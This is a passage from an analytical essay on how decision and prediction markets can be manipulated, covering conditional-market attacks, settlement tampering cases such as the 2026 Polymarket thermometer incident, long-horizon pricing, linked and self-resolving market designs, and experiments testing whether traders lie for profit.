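$1,000,000 / $0.04 = 25 million tokens.

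If they sell only 10 million, he loses $400,000 on the tokens and receives $1 million from the treasury. If the proposal fails, the exchange cancels his purchases, and he loses only the cost of submitting it.

If the payment is the only harm, a fall of two cents per token means there are 50 million tokens, so the 25 million that sceptics would have to sell are half the total. (The post also counts further damage to the organisation's finances, which would make the share smaller.) Without the 2 percent margin, he would overpay by only two cents per token, and sceptics would have to sell every token, because his gain equals the combined loss of all the holders. The margin protects better against small thefts. For example, selling about 4.5 million tokens, or 9 percent, would be enough against a $100,000 transfer from the same organisation.

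Anyone who sells to the proposer earns four cents per token, which is the subsidy Hanson describes. The post gives two reasons why too few people may sell. Many holders value their tokens at well above the market price, and selling means giving them up if the proposal passes. Letting people sell tokens they don't own would bring in outsiders, but those who take large positions could lose a lot of money if they are wrong about the proposal.

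The proposer also needs a lot of money. Buying 10 million tokens at $1.02 would take $10.2 million and leave him with tokens worth $9.8 million, perhaps a fifth of the total. Selling that many would probably push the price down. The calculation of his $600,000 profit doesn't include the loss from this drop or the cost of the capital, so the profit has to cover both. He could also push down the other price by selling failure contracts until they cost about $0.96. These trades would be cancelled if the proposal succeeded, but he would need tokens to sell, and he would lose four cents on each if it failed.

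### Other ways to pass a bad proposal

A proposer may wait to see how much opposition there is before deciding whether to do the work. In the post's example, he asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership that would cost him $180,000 to deliver. He buys tokens to support the price, and will lose $0.03 on each if he doesn't deliver. If sceptics sell him 4 million tokens, he skips the work and loses $120,000. If they sell him 10 million, skipping it would cost him $300,000, so he delivers the partnership, and the tokens are then worth what he paid. The organisation has no legal claim against him if the contract lets him choose whether to deliver.

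Vagueness can also keep sceptics out of the market. Suppose a proposer asks for $750,000 for a trading arrangement whose details are confidential until approval. A sceptic thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the deal is bad. If she sells a million tokens, she will make $26,000 if it is bad and lose $60,000 if it is good. Her expected loss is $8,400, so she doesn't trade, even though she thinks the proposal is probably bad.

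A proposer can exploit decision selection bias by submitting a plan just before important news about it. The post describes a $600,000 advertising campaign with a 20 percent chance of including a valuable partner. The campaign would be worth $1.2 million with the partner and $100,000 without, so on average it would lose $280,000. Traders expect it to pass mainly if the partner joins, so they price it as if the partner will probably join.

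The last method is a threat. A company that provides trading services asks for a $500,000 renewal worth only $100,000 to the organisation, and says it will withdraw its services if the proposal fails. The threat lowers the failure price to $0.965, so the proposal needs a price of only about $0.984 to pass. Its fair price is $0.99, so it passes. Both prices are accurate, so no better-informed trader could profit by correcting them. A board could refuse to pay on principle, hoping to discourage further threats, but the decision rule compares only the two prices.

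The post recommends short selling against overpriced proposals and random decisions against badly timed ones. The only defence it offers against vague proposals, optional promises and threats is to have trusted reviewers reject them before trading begins. These reviewers could approve their own bad proposals and block proposals from other people, so the organisation would again depend on the integrity of a few people. The post leaves open whether a better defence exists.

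One commenter replied that if an extractive proposal passed, token holders would discount the token by more than the amount taken. In one case, a developer asked a cooperative to hire him at above-market pay while it was cutting staff. The commenter estimated the direct harm at 1 or 2 percent of the token's value, but would have demanded a discount of 5 to 10 percent if the proposal passed, because an organisation that gives in once may do so again. A discount of that size would lower the fair price in the $1 million example to between $0.90 and $0.95, so sceptics would have to sell only 8 to 14 million tokens to make the attack unprofitable.

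The post's author answered that the next proposal would face the same test, so approving one doesn't by itself make another likely to pass. Approval may reveal that the organisation was already easy to rob. The extra discount is then decision selection bias, which helps here but would disappear if the decision were randomised. Many holders might also keep their tokens despite expecting the larger loss. The commenter's remaining point is that a successful theft encourages other thieves, though it may lead the organisation to tighten its defences.

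### Pork, Inc.

The January 2026 argument about the bronze bull also covers manipulation when bets rarely settle. In its example, two companies want a government contract. Honest Little Guy would do better work, but Pork, Inc. has more money. One time in a hundred, officials award the contract by coin flip and the bets on the winner stand. Otherwise, they cancel all bets and choose the company with the higher price about 80 percent of the time.

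If Pork keeps its own price higher, it wins a contract worth *B* with a probability of 0.99 × 0.8, or 79.2 percent. It pays for its bets only if officials flip the coin and Pork wins, which happens 0.5 percent of the time. If *L* is what it loses then, its expected gain is

0.792 × *B* − 0.005 × *L*.

Pork comes out ahead as long as *L* is less than about 158 times *B*, so for a $1 million contract it could risk up to about $158 million.

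This figure assumes that the whole contract is profit and that Pork could never win without manipulation. Suppose Pork keeps 10 percent of the contract as profit, and officials who ignore the prices choose the other company, so Pork would win about 20 percent of the time anyway. The limit then falls to about 12 times the contract's value. But *L* is Pork's loss, which may be much smaller than the amount it spends. If it pays 60 cents for contracts worth 50 cents, it expects to lose a sixth of what it spent.

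The multiple of 158 also overstates the harm of rare settlement. At that limit, Pork expects to lose 0.5 percent of $158 million, or $790,000, and the traders who bet against it expect to gain the same amount. If winning bets always stood, Pork could afford to lose up to $1 million each time it won, which comes to $800,000 on average. The average subsidy to honest traders is therefore almost the same in both cases, but with rare settlement they would collect it only once in 200 contracts.

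The harder problem for those traders is the interest they lose while they wait. Locking up $158 million for a month at 5 percent annual interest would cost about $660,000, most of their expected gain. Lottery collateral would reduce this cost for them, but also for Pork. The advantage would then go to whoever could better tolerate a small chance of a huge loss. Few sensible companies would accept a one in 200 chance of losing $158 million to win a $1 million contract, unless they expected to default. Officials can also ignore a price that a bidder is visibly propping up, whereas the calculation is based on their following it 80 percent of the time regardless.

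### Deducting the stake from the payment

An organiser who knows what an adviser would gain from each decision can subtract that gain from the adviser's pay. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) gives the example of a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. She asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner and will get a small kickback if she rents the hall.

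Suppose the kickback is $200, each point of the quadratic score is worth $1,000, and the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is 50 percent or more. The forecaster believes the chance of rain is 40 percent.

| Forecast of rain | Venue | Expected score payment | Total with kickback | Total if the mayor deducts $200 for the hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (honest) | Park | $520 | $520 | $520 |
| 50% | Hall | $500 | $700 | $500 |

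After the deduction, she gains nothing from the choice of venue, so she does best by being honest. Boutilier proves that any payment formula that makes honesty optimal for such a forecaster must be a proper score minus her benefit from the decision. She doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold in advance, as long as she can check which venue the mayor chose.

She might still refuse to take part. If the kickback were $2,000 and she thought the mayor would rent the hall without her advice, she could earn it by saying nothing. An honest forecast might earn her as little as $500, so the mayor would have to add a fixed fee of $1,500. Boutilier therefore recommends consulting experts whose interests are small or match those of the decision maker. Buying honest advice from Pork could cost nearly as much as the contract is worth to it.

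The mayor also has to know the size of the kickback. If she underestimates it at $150 and deducts that amount, the forecaster still gains $50 when the mayor rents the hall. Under the quadratic rule, $50 is enough to make the forecaster shift her forecast by up to about 16 percentage points. The forecaster would still lie if she believed the chance of rain was 40 percent, but not if she believed it was 30. Boutilier proves general limits of this kind. The harm is also limited, because a small lie can change the decision only when the two options are almost equally good for the mayor. Making the scores worth ten times as much would reduce the possible shift to 5 points, but it would cost the town much more.

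Boutilier's method works less well in a market. A trader who likes the current decision may prefer to leave a wrong forecast uncorrected. To prevent this, the sponsor may have to pay each expert separately rather than once for the whole market. The cost is lower if all the experts have the same stake, as colleagues in one division of a company might. The sponsor also has to know who is trading, but people with hidden interests can trade through others.

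Another obstacle for OldTek is that its board never sees what would have happened under the decision it rejected. The mayor doesn't have this problem, because she will see whether it rains wherever she holds the ceremony and can always score the forecast. Deducting the chief executive's stake would remove his special interest, but he could still profit from the refunds like any neutral trader.

### Changing the result

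A trader can also manipulate the outcome measure instead of the price. In April 2026, someone may have tampered with a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. Polymarket, a large online prediction market, used readings from the airport's weather station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the reading rose unexpectedly by 4°C on the evening of April 6 and by 5°C on the evening of April 15, when it went from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. People had bet about $1.4 million on the two days combined, and the total for each day was more than double the usual amount.

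According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026), one trader bet $119 that the temperature would exceed about 18°C on April 15 and made a profit of $21,398. The trader deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Météo-France, the French weather service, told DL News that it had filed a police complaint based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the data. Polymarket switched to a station at another airport on April 19. Pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the same readings, so tampering could have endangered people with no connection to the bets.

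Hanson's proposal to use the median of several agencies' measurements would defeat an attack on a single instrument. Kalshi, another large prediction market, instead partnered with The Weather Company in August to strengthen its settlement data (Claims Journal, *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You*, 2026).

Some measures depend on a person's account of what happened. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) says strangers asked him to change "missile" to "interceptor debris" in his Times of Israel report that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh on March 10. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and a missile that Israel intercepted didn't count. One person circulated a forged email in which Fabian agreed to the change, and another gambler offered a fellow journalist a share of the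 winnings to persuade him to make it. A man who said the report would cost his side $900,000 then sent Fabian threats that mentioned his parents and siblings. The Washington Post reviewed one of the messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026). Fabian left the report unchanged and went to the police, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved.

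Traders can also manipulate a market price that is used to measure an outcome. In February 2026 Polymarket began offering bets on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise or fall over five minutes. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that some traders bought or sold Bitcoin in the last few seconds to make their bets win. Bitcoin's price usually returned to normal within ten seconds. In the affected periods, bets whose price implied more than a 90 percent chance of winning lost about a third of the time. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes the paper's estimate that 821 of the roughly 243,000 people who traded the contract took $8.2 million this way.

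In August Polymarket began settling these bets on a 60-second average price. The traders who had profited by pushing the price at the last second made $3,168 per manipulated period before the change and $6 after it. OldTek could likewise settle its contracts on the average share price over several months, so that nobody could win by moving the price on the final day.

Averaging doesn't help against someone who controls the result for the whole period. A chief executive who keeps his job by buying overpriced retention contracts then runs the company during the year that determines their payout. He could recover his losses by postponing maintenance or research until after settlement. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models a similar conflict, in which two people trade on the result of a vote and then cast votes themselves.

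Traders who foresee such interference will include it in their forecasts. If they expect a plan's managers to inflate its results, they will pay more for that plan's contracts, and it may win over a better plan whose results would be reported honestly. The danger is greater for a ten-year plan than for a bet on Bitcoin, because the plan's managers have years to influence the figures and may help compile them.

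## Thin trading and distant outcomes

Few people would trade on most ten-year plans. Hanson points out that traders must agree on what to trade and when. Anyone who leaves an offer open in a quiet market risks having it accepted only after news has made it a bad deal. Traders therefore gather in a few busy markets and leave the rest empty. In sports betting, interest falls quickly as questions become narrower. *LOPMM* (2026) counted 11.4 million trades in one week on Kalshi's parlays, which are bets that several events will all happen. These trades covered 5.76 million different combinations, an average of about two trades per combination.

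A sponsor can make up for missing traders with an automated market maker. Polymarket started with one and later switched to matching traders' own orders, a change that prediction markets made "once volume arrived", according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). A market on a city's bus routes will probably never have that volume, so its sponsor will have to keep funding the market maker.

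### What a subsidy buys

Suppose a city is considering 50 plans and wants to know whether each would meet its targets for cost, journey times and jobs after two years and after ten. That takes 50 × 3 × 2, or 300, yes-or-no markets. If *b* is 10,000 and prices open at 50 cents, the logarithmic market maker can lose at most $6,931 in each market, or about $2.08 million in all. But if the city adopts only one plan, the exchange refunds all trades on the other 49, so only six markets settle and the city loses at most $41,600.

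The price is low because the city is offering traders very little. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on LessWrong, shows that a trader's expected profit is *b* times the information she adds, measured as the average reduction in uncertainty. If her research will move a forecast from 50 percent to either 40 or 60, she can expect to earn

*b* × [ 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ] ≈ 0.0201 × *b*,

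or $201. Improving all six forecasts for one plan would earn her about $1,200 if the city adopted it. If all 50 plans are equally likely to be adopted, she can expect $24. She would earn even less for finding a fault, because the discovery would make a refund more likely.

The city could raise *b* to make research worthwhile for traders. If five days of research on a plan cost $2,500, *b* would have to be about 1.03 million, and the city could lose up to $4.3 million. It would lose that much only if traders became certain of the right answer in all six markets. If they improve each forecast by ten points, the expected cost is $125,000, the same as paying someone $2,500 to study each of the 50 plans. The market therefore doesn't make research cheaper, but the city doesn't need to know whom to hire.

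With a shortlist of three finalists, each equally likely to win, *b* could fall to about 62,000 and the maximum loss to about $258,000. But someone would have to choose the finalists without the markets' help.

These figures assume that one person studies each plan. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) models traders racing for a reward that goes only to the first to correct the price. If a trader's chance of finding the answer rises in proportion to her spending, two or more traders will together spend as much as the answer is expected to be worth. Traders may also hold back what they know. In one example, an event has a 2 percent chance and each trader's information is right 80 percent of the time. The third report earns more than the first or second, so a trader who thinks she is first will wait. The paper suggests collecting all reports by a deadline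 and giving every honest trader the same expected reward.

### The price of waiting

Besides doing research, traders give up the interest their money could earn elsewhere. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a target is met in ten years trades at 50 cents. Over that time, a bond paying 5 percent a year turns 50 cents into 81.4 cents. Buying the contract therefore beats the bond on average only if the target has more than an 81.4 percent chance of being met. Betting against the target also takes 50 cents, and beats the bond only if the chance is below 18.6 percent. The price must be wrong by more than 31 points before a trader can expect to earn more by correcting it than by holding the bond.

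Other prices can be further off. Nobody should pay more than 61 cents even for a certain success, because 61.4 cents in bonds will grow to $1 by the time the market pays out. A target with only a 5 percent chance can trade at almost 42 cents, because anyone who bets against it must stake the other 58 cents to get back 95 cents on average, about what bonds would return. A trader can sell early if the price moves her way, but the next buyer also has to wait for the payout, so she can profit this way only if other people soon come to agree with her.

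Someone who buys a conditional contract must also wait for the decision on whether to adopt the plan. Suppose the plan has a one in ten chance of adoption and the result comes ten years after the trade. The table shows how likely success must be, if the plan is adopted, for a contract bought at 50 cents to be a better investment than the bond.

| Time until the decision | Stakes earn nothing | Stakes earn 3.25% | Stakes earn 5% |
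|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 59% | 50% |
| One month | 84% | 60% | 50% |
| Six months | 99% | 64% | 50% |
| One year | Never worth buying | 68% | 50% |

If the decision takes a year and stakes earn nothing, the trader loses 2.5 cents of interest nine times out of ten, and the profit in the tenth case wouldn't cover those losses even if success were guaranteed. Lottery collateral would bring the threshold back to 81 percent, because it removes the interest lost before the decision but not the interest lost in the years after it.

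Polymarket offered the 3.25 percent rate on some long-dated positions in July 2026, according to *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026). The table assumes that the whole dollar behind each contract earns interest, which goes to whoever wins the dollar. Polymarket and Kalshi instead pay interest on a position's current market value, as Maresca (2026) explains in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* If a contract falls from 50 cents to 25, its owner earns interest only on the 25. Betting with index fund shares, as Hanson proposed, would avoid this.

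### How far real prices are off

For months, Polymarket traders could pay about 96 cents for a contract that would return $1 unless Jesus Christ came back in 2025. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, treat such prices as the chance of winning multiplied by a discount for the wait. They found that Polymarket contracts that stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week won more often than their prices implied, and that the gap grew by about 1.7 percentage points for every extra 100 days until settlement. Discounts equivalent to an annual return of 3 to 7 percent explained 48 to 88 percent of that growth.

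Gebele and Matthes left out markets whose prices later reversed sharply. This removed many contracts that failed, so some of the apparent discount may have been reasonable doubt. They also found that near-certain contracts stayed closer to $1 on Kalshi, which pays interest on collateral, although the two exchanges differ in other ways.

Maresca cites a larger estimate by Page and Clemen (2013), who studied 1,787 markets on Intrade, an earlier exchange. More than 100 days before settlement, prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by 4.7 to 10.9 points, with contracts on unlikely events priced too high and those on likely events too low. The interest traders forgo on their stakes can explain this pattern. At a price of 20 cents, a two-cent error is worth 10 percent of the buyer's stake, but only 2.5 percent of the 80 cents staked on the other side. At low prices, buyers therefore correct underpricing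 more readily than sellers correct overpricing, and the opposite happens at high prices.

Distant events are also harder to predict, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of waiting. Maresca simulated 400 markets, each with ten traders run by the language model GPT-5.2. Each trader had $10,000 and saw 200 random draws that gave evidence of the event's true probability, which was either 5 or 95 percent. Traders could also invest in bonds paying 4 percent or in riskier assets with an expected return of 10 percent.

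| | Average error of final price | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 75% |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 17% |
| Two years, with interest | 2.1 points | 62% |

The longer wait added 0.72 points to the error, compared with about 6 points in a theoretical model, and paying interest removed roughly 83 percent of the increase. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem. The experiment shows that prices can stay fairly accurate when informed people commit little money. But the traders received good information for free, so the results don't show whether anyone would spend a week studying a plan for a reward two years away.

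### Chains of shorter markets

One way to pay traders sooner is to settle each market on the next one. The blog post *Iterative Prediction Markets* proposes a series of yearly markets in which people bet on which way the following year's market will lean. Only the last market settles on the event. A reader objected that if the event were rolling a six on a die in 2030, traders in each earlier market would be almost sure that the next one would lean towards "no", so the prices would not reflect the true chance of one in six.

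Paying out the next market's actual price would preserve the probability, but the reader noticed that it would also preserve the discount. Suppose bonds pay 5 percent a year and everyone knows that a target will be met. The last market opens at 95 cents, because its buyers wait a year for $1. The one before it opens at 91 cents, and the first of ten opens at 61 cents, the same price as a single ten-year contract. Paying interest on stakes would remove the discount, but it would do the same for the single contract. The chain's advantage over the single contract is that each trader is sure to be paid after a year.

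That payment rewards accuracy only if the next market will be more accurate. Suppose the price is 50 cents and a trader knows it should be 70. To earn more than she would from the bond, she needs next year's price to be above 52.5 cents, so other traders must correct more than an eighth of the error within a year. If she expects their beliefs to stay the same, she won't buy. The error can persist from one market to the next until the event is close, years after the city has chosen its plan. The final settlement keeps the first price accurate only if traders in each of nine rounds expect the next round's price to be more accurate.

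The city could instead settle the market after two years, based on a panel's estimate of how likely the plan is to meet its ten-year target. To justify paying 50 cents, a trader would need to expect an estimate above 55 percent, whereas the ten-year market would require an 81 percent chance of success. The panel would have seen two years of results, which are a better basis for settlement than another market's price. But traders would be paid to predict the panel's estimate, including its mistakes. Someone who knew of a slowly developing defect that the panel would miss could not profit by betting on it.

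*A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science* (Klett, 2026) describes a market with no final settlement, in which contracts on a scientific idea never expire. Traders forecast individual experiments in separate markets, and the scientist who runs an experiment may trade on its result. She must take her profit as options on the idea, and she must choose their direction for each possible result in advance. The dealers who sell her the options hedge by trading the idea's contract in the same direction, so favourable results create demand for that contract.

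Buyers are therefore forecasting future experiments, which for a transport plan might be pilot projects. This ties the price to evidence only while people keep running informative pilots and traders keep funding them. If either stops, an idea's contract has no payout to support its price. Klett presents the scheme as a theoretical framework and reports no trial.

### Linking related markets

Refunds tie up profits as well as stakes. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) describes a trader who buys 100 contracts at €0.50 and sells them at €0.75. The exchange can't let her withdraw the €25 profit, because it will have to undo both trades if the plan is rejected. The post recommends joint contracts like those Hanson proposed in 1996, which need no refunds. The equivalent trades in joint contracts return her stake at once and leave her with a claim to €25 if the plan is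 adopted. If adoption has a one in ten chance, she can sell that claim for about €2.50. But joint contracts also allow bets on the decision itself, and Othman and Sandholm showed that the last trader can exploit this.

Hanson's combinatorial market uses a single market maker to cover every combination of outcomes and keep all the prices consistent. The city's six targets under one plan have 64 possible combinations. The maximum loss is *b* ln 64, or 6 × *b* ln 2, which is the same $41,600 as for six separate markets. But the combinatorial market also lets traders forecast whether the ten-year target will be met if the two-year target is missed.

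If the market also covers which of the 50 plans will be adopted, it has 3,200 combinations and the maximum loss rises to about $80,700. The city would spend up to $39,100 of that on forecasts of its own decision.

A combinatorial market makes better use of a few traders because they need to enter knowledge relevant to several plans only once. If the market includes fuel prices, a trader who expects them to rise can bet on that directly. The forecasts for all the plans that depend on fuel then adjust, and her bet settles no matter which plan the city adopts.

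*LOPMM* tested a linked market maker by replaying trades from Kalshi during 83 games. Separate market makers for each parlay lost $174,050 in total, while the linked one made $31 with the same value of *b*. The linked market maker lost less in 64 of the 83 games. These totals are only a rough guide, because bettors would have faced different prices under either system and might have traded differently. Much of the saving probably comes from not paying for the same information in multiple parlays.

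The city's 300 yes-or-no questions have 2³⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, far too many for a computer to list, so a working version of the method has to ignore most of the links between the questions. Traders also still have to wait for the event itself, because it settles their bets.

### Settling on later forecasts or evidence

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, score traders against the last forecast instead of the outcome. Traders take turns reporting, and after each report the market has a small chance of closing. A trader receives what she would have earned on average under the logarithmic rule if the final forecast were the event's true probability. With *b* at 10,000, someone who raised the forecast from 50 to 60 percent would earn $607 if the final forecast was 70 percent and lose $204 if it was 50 percent. The last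 few traders receive a flat fee instead. To average 50 traders paid by score and ten by fee, the organiser would set the chance of closing after each report at one in sixty.

The final trader has seen all the earlier reports. If everyone is honest, a trader should expect the final forecast to match her current belief on average, so she does best to report that belief. She might still be tempted to exaggerate, because the final trader will take her report into account and a more confident final forecast can pay her more. Traders who report between her and the final trader reduce this influence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with enough of these traders, no trader gains by lying if the rest are honest.

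This removes the ten-year wait and the refunds. The market can close within weeks, and it can pay for forecasts of all 50 plans, including those the city rejects. A trader would earn the full $201 for a ten-point improvement, instead of an expected $4. But the city would have to pay in all 300 markets, and could lose the full $2.08 million plus the flat fees.

The proof requires traders to start from the same beliefs and to have independent information about the truth. If most of them have instead read the same consultant's report and the report is wrong, the final forecast will probably be wrong too, and the market will pay the traders who believed it. Traders could also all repeat one number, but then they would earn nothing. An organiser who knows some reliable forecasters can place them last, so that the market scores earlier forecasts against theirs. Srinivasan and colleagues say the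 most important next step is to test the design on real questions.

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes markets that pay traders for evidence as well as forecasts. The main example is a market on which of several AI models is best at a task. Traders submit test questions with answers, and each question counts in favour of the models that answer it correctly. After a fixed number of questions, a lottery determines the winner. A model's weight in the lottery is e^(*θ*/*τ*), where *θ* is the share of questions it answered correctly and *τ* is a number set by the organiser.

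When a trader submits useful evidence, *b* falls for later traders and she keeps the money this saves. She earns it without risk, even if she leaves the forecast unchanged, and she earns most when the market is least certain. The organiser's maximum loss is still the opening *b* times ln *n*.

The lottery limits what traders can gain by withholding evidence. Suppose there are two models and a trader has 5 of the 100 questions. To guarantee that she can't shift either model's chance of winning by more than 2.5 percentage points, the organiser must set *τ* to at least 1. But then a model that answers 80 percent of the questions correctly has only a 60 percent chance of winning against one that answers 40 percent correctly. Even a model that answers every question correctly has only a 73 percent chance against one that answers none correctly. Hossain and colleagues reply that a decision maker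 can ignore the price and read the evidence.

An AI judge decides which evidence to accept. Anyone who disagrees can stake money on a challenge, and the same judge then reconsiders. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge remains a central point of failure. The design suits their example because a model's test answers largely establish how good it is, whereas a city's feasibility studies can't establish how a plan will turn out in ten years. Supporters of the plan could also submit many accurate, relevant studies that all favour it, and the lottery would count each one.

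### Payoffs nobody can collect

A contract that pays $1 if humanity becomes extinct should trade near zero however likely extinction is, because its owner could never spend the dollar. In the formula that Gebele and Matthes use, the discount would reduce the payoff's value to zero.

The same problem distorts forecasts of welfare. Suppose a risky plan would bring welfare to 80 if humanity survives, but has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, which counts as zero. Its expected welfare is 76. A cautious plan would bring welfare to 78 with no such risk. Traders care only about profits in cases where they survive, so the risky plan's contract trades at 80 and the cautious plan's at 78. The highest-price rule adopts the risky plan. A trader who knows about the danger can't profit by pushing the price down to 76, since she would lose money if humanity survived and gain nothing if it didn't.

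This effect is weaker for lesser disasters. If a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening and the exchange has an even chance of surviving it, a $1 contract on the disaster is worth about 5 cents. It may be worth more to people who would badly need the money, if they trust the exchange to pay.

Someone who fears extinction could instead borrow money now and repay it only if the world survives. If she thinks extinction has a 10 percent chance within ten years, she should accept an interest rate of up to about 6.1 percent when others pay 5. But a lender could easily charge that much extra just because he doubts she will repay. He could demand collateral, but then the borrower would have to lock up the money she wanted to spend.

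Self-resolving markets pay traders before the event, so traders who bet on human extinction could collect their winnings. The markets' forecasts of extinction would depend entirely on what traders already know, since nobody could ever compare them with an actual extinction.

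## What experiments have found

In theory, a trader who wants only profit should lie whenever refunds make lying profitable. In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (2017), Florian Teschner, David Rothschild and Henner Gimpel tested whether people do this. They hired people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, to trade in pairs of conditional markets.

### Two urns and one trader

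In one experiment, 398 people bet on two urns of 100 balls each. In each urn, either 32 or 68 of the balls were black. A computerised decision maker was programmed to try to draw a black ball, but it had no direct information about which urn gave the better chance. Separate markets forecast the chance of drawing a black ball from each urn, with prices quoted by a logarithmic market maker. Each trader saw exactly how many black balls each urn held and traded alone for eight rounds, with different opening prices each time. The researchers assigned each trader to one of four decision rules.

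| Decision rule | Traders | Worse urn had the higher price | Decision maker chose the worse urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from both urns | 67 | 17.4% | No choice to make |
| Flip a coin | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Lottery favouring the higher price | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Highest-price rule | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Traders can't profit from lying if the decision maker draws from both urns or flips a coin, so those groups served as controls. Under the other two rules, lying was profitable in about half the rounds. For instance, the better urn's price might start near its true value and the worse urn's price far from it. The trader could then gain most by correcting the worse urn's price, but the correction counted only if the decision maker chose that urn.

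Lying paid five times as much as honesty on average, and the researchers made this opportunity easy to notice. They excluded nearly half of the applicants for failing a quiz on the rules, and the trading screen displayed the expected payout in each market.

Some traders lied for profit. In rounds where lying paid, the total error in the two prices was 5.7 points higher under the highest-price rule than when the decision maker drew from both urns. In the other rounds, the decision rule made no clear difference, which suggests that traders were responding to the incentive, not just confused by the rule. The article marks the 5.7-point effect as significant at the 1 percent level, but the standard error is 2.6 points, so chance alone would produce an effect that large about 3 percent of the time.

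The table understates the effect because it includes rounds in which lying wasn't profitable. The article's regression estimates imply that in rounds where lying was profitable, the worse urn had the higher price about 27 percent of the time under the highest-price rule, against 19 percent when the decision maker drew from both urns. The incentive therefore reversed only about one in ten of the rankings that would otherwise have been correct. If every trader had found the most profitable strategy, the worse urn would have had the higher price close to 100 percent of the time under the highest-price rule.

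Ordinary mistakes did more damage. Even in the control groups, where traders knew the right prices and had no reason to lie, the two errors added up to about 30 points. The researchers think most traders push a price towards their own estimate out of habit, and report feeling tempted to do so themselves in practice runs where lying would have earned them more.

### An incomplete test of the lottery

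Chen and colleagues proved that choosing among all the options by lottery can make honesty the best strategy. In the urn experiment, however, price errors rose by 5.8 points under the lottery, as much as under the highest-price rule. The decision maker also chose the worse urn 40 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that randomising makes decisions worse without reducing manipulation.

Their lottery lacked two features of the design that Chen and colleagues recommend. The article doesn't mention dividing payments by the probability of each choice, and the traders didn't know how likely the decision maker was to go against the prices. Without that division, a trader still earns more if the decision maker chooses the urn whose price the trader corrected, so theory predicts some lying under this lottery too.

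The 40 percent figure depends heavily on the odds the researchers chose. Prices ranked the urns wrongly only 21.5 percent of the time, so the lottery must have picked the higher-priced urn in about two rounds out of three. If it had picked that urn 99 times out of 100, the same prices would have led to the worse urn about 22 percent of the time. Scaled payments might also have reduced ranking errors to 18.9 percent, the rate in the coin-flip group. With the same 99-in-100 odds, the decision maker would then have chosen the worse urn 19.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than under the highest-price rule.

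### Does a second trader remove the problem?

In a further experiment, the researchers put 186 people into pairs. Both members knew the contents of the urns and traded in the same two markets. They had three minutes to trade in the first round and two minutes in each later round. The decision maker followed either the highest-price rule or a coin flip. A trader who lied now risked losing money if her partner corrected the price before time ran out.

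The researchers found no more error under the highest-price rule than under the coin flip, and concluded that a second trader eliminates manipulation. The data are too sparse to support this. In rounds where lying was profitable, error fell by an estimated 0.6 points, with a standard error of 5.0, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 9. When people traded alone, error rose by 5.7 points compared with drawing from both urns and by 7.8 compared with the coin flip. The experiment with pairs can't rule out a rise of the same size.

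This experiment had only 283 rounds in which lying paid, compared with 1,548 when people traded alone, so it could have reliably detected only a rise of about 14 points or more. The worse urn had the higher price in about 27 percent of these rounds under the highest-price rule and 24 percent under the coin flip, a difference that chance could easily explain.

A second trader should still help, because she can profit by reversing a misleading trade if she has time. The article mentions the American Civics Exchange, a market on political events that froze its prices once a month and awarded prizes based on traders' positions at that moment. In the first month, traders moved prices just before the freeze, when nobody had time to respond. The exchange then switched to a random, unannounced closing time.

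Those traders found the trick within a month. The Mechanical Turk participants had about 15 minutes and earned roughly $2.50 on average for the whole session. When they traded alone under the highest-price rule and could have profited by lying, their ranking errors became more frequent over the eight rounds. But errors also became more frequent in the control groups, so the increase may have had nothing to do with learning to lie.

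### The coin market

Other traders exploited refunds much more readily. In 2025 Bolton Bailey ran Dynomight's two-coin example as a play-money market on Manifold. Under the rules quoted on Overcoming Bias, Bailey would reveal the nature of coin B 24 hours before trading closed.

Until the reveal, traders priced coin B far above coin A, although they all knew that coin A was slightly more likely to land heads. An organiser who relied on the market two days before it closed would have picked coin B. By the close, the prices correctly reflected each coin's chance of heads. Dynomight took the early prices as confirmation that refunds distort forecasts, while Hanson blamed the timing of the reveal.

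The accurate closing prices are weak evidence for Hanson's remedy. After the reveal, everyone knew which side coin B was certain to land on, so pricing it took no skill. Bailey's rules also left out the daily draw that Dynomight designed to make the bias last until the close. And a market with published odds and a scheduled announcement can't show how often important news reaches real decision makers after people have traded, which the two sides still dispute.

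The result does show that some traders will act on the value of a refund once they understand it. These traders had an easier task than those in the urn experiment. Anyone who bought coin B early could see that she would either win or get her money back, whereas a trader in the urn experiment had to push a price away from what she knew to be true. Dynomight had also published the reasoning before Bailey opened the market, so traders could have read how to profit from it.

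### Paying people to mislead

In the urn and coin markets, nobody cared which option won. Other researchers have paid some traders to distort prices, usually in ordinary prediction markets without refunds.

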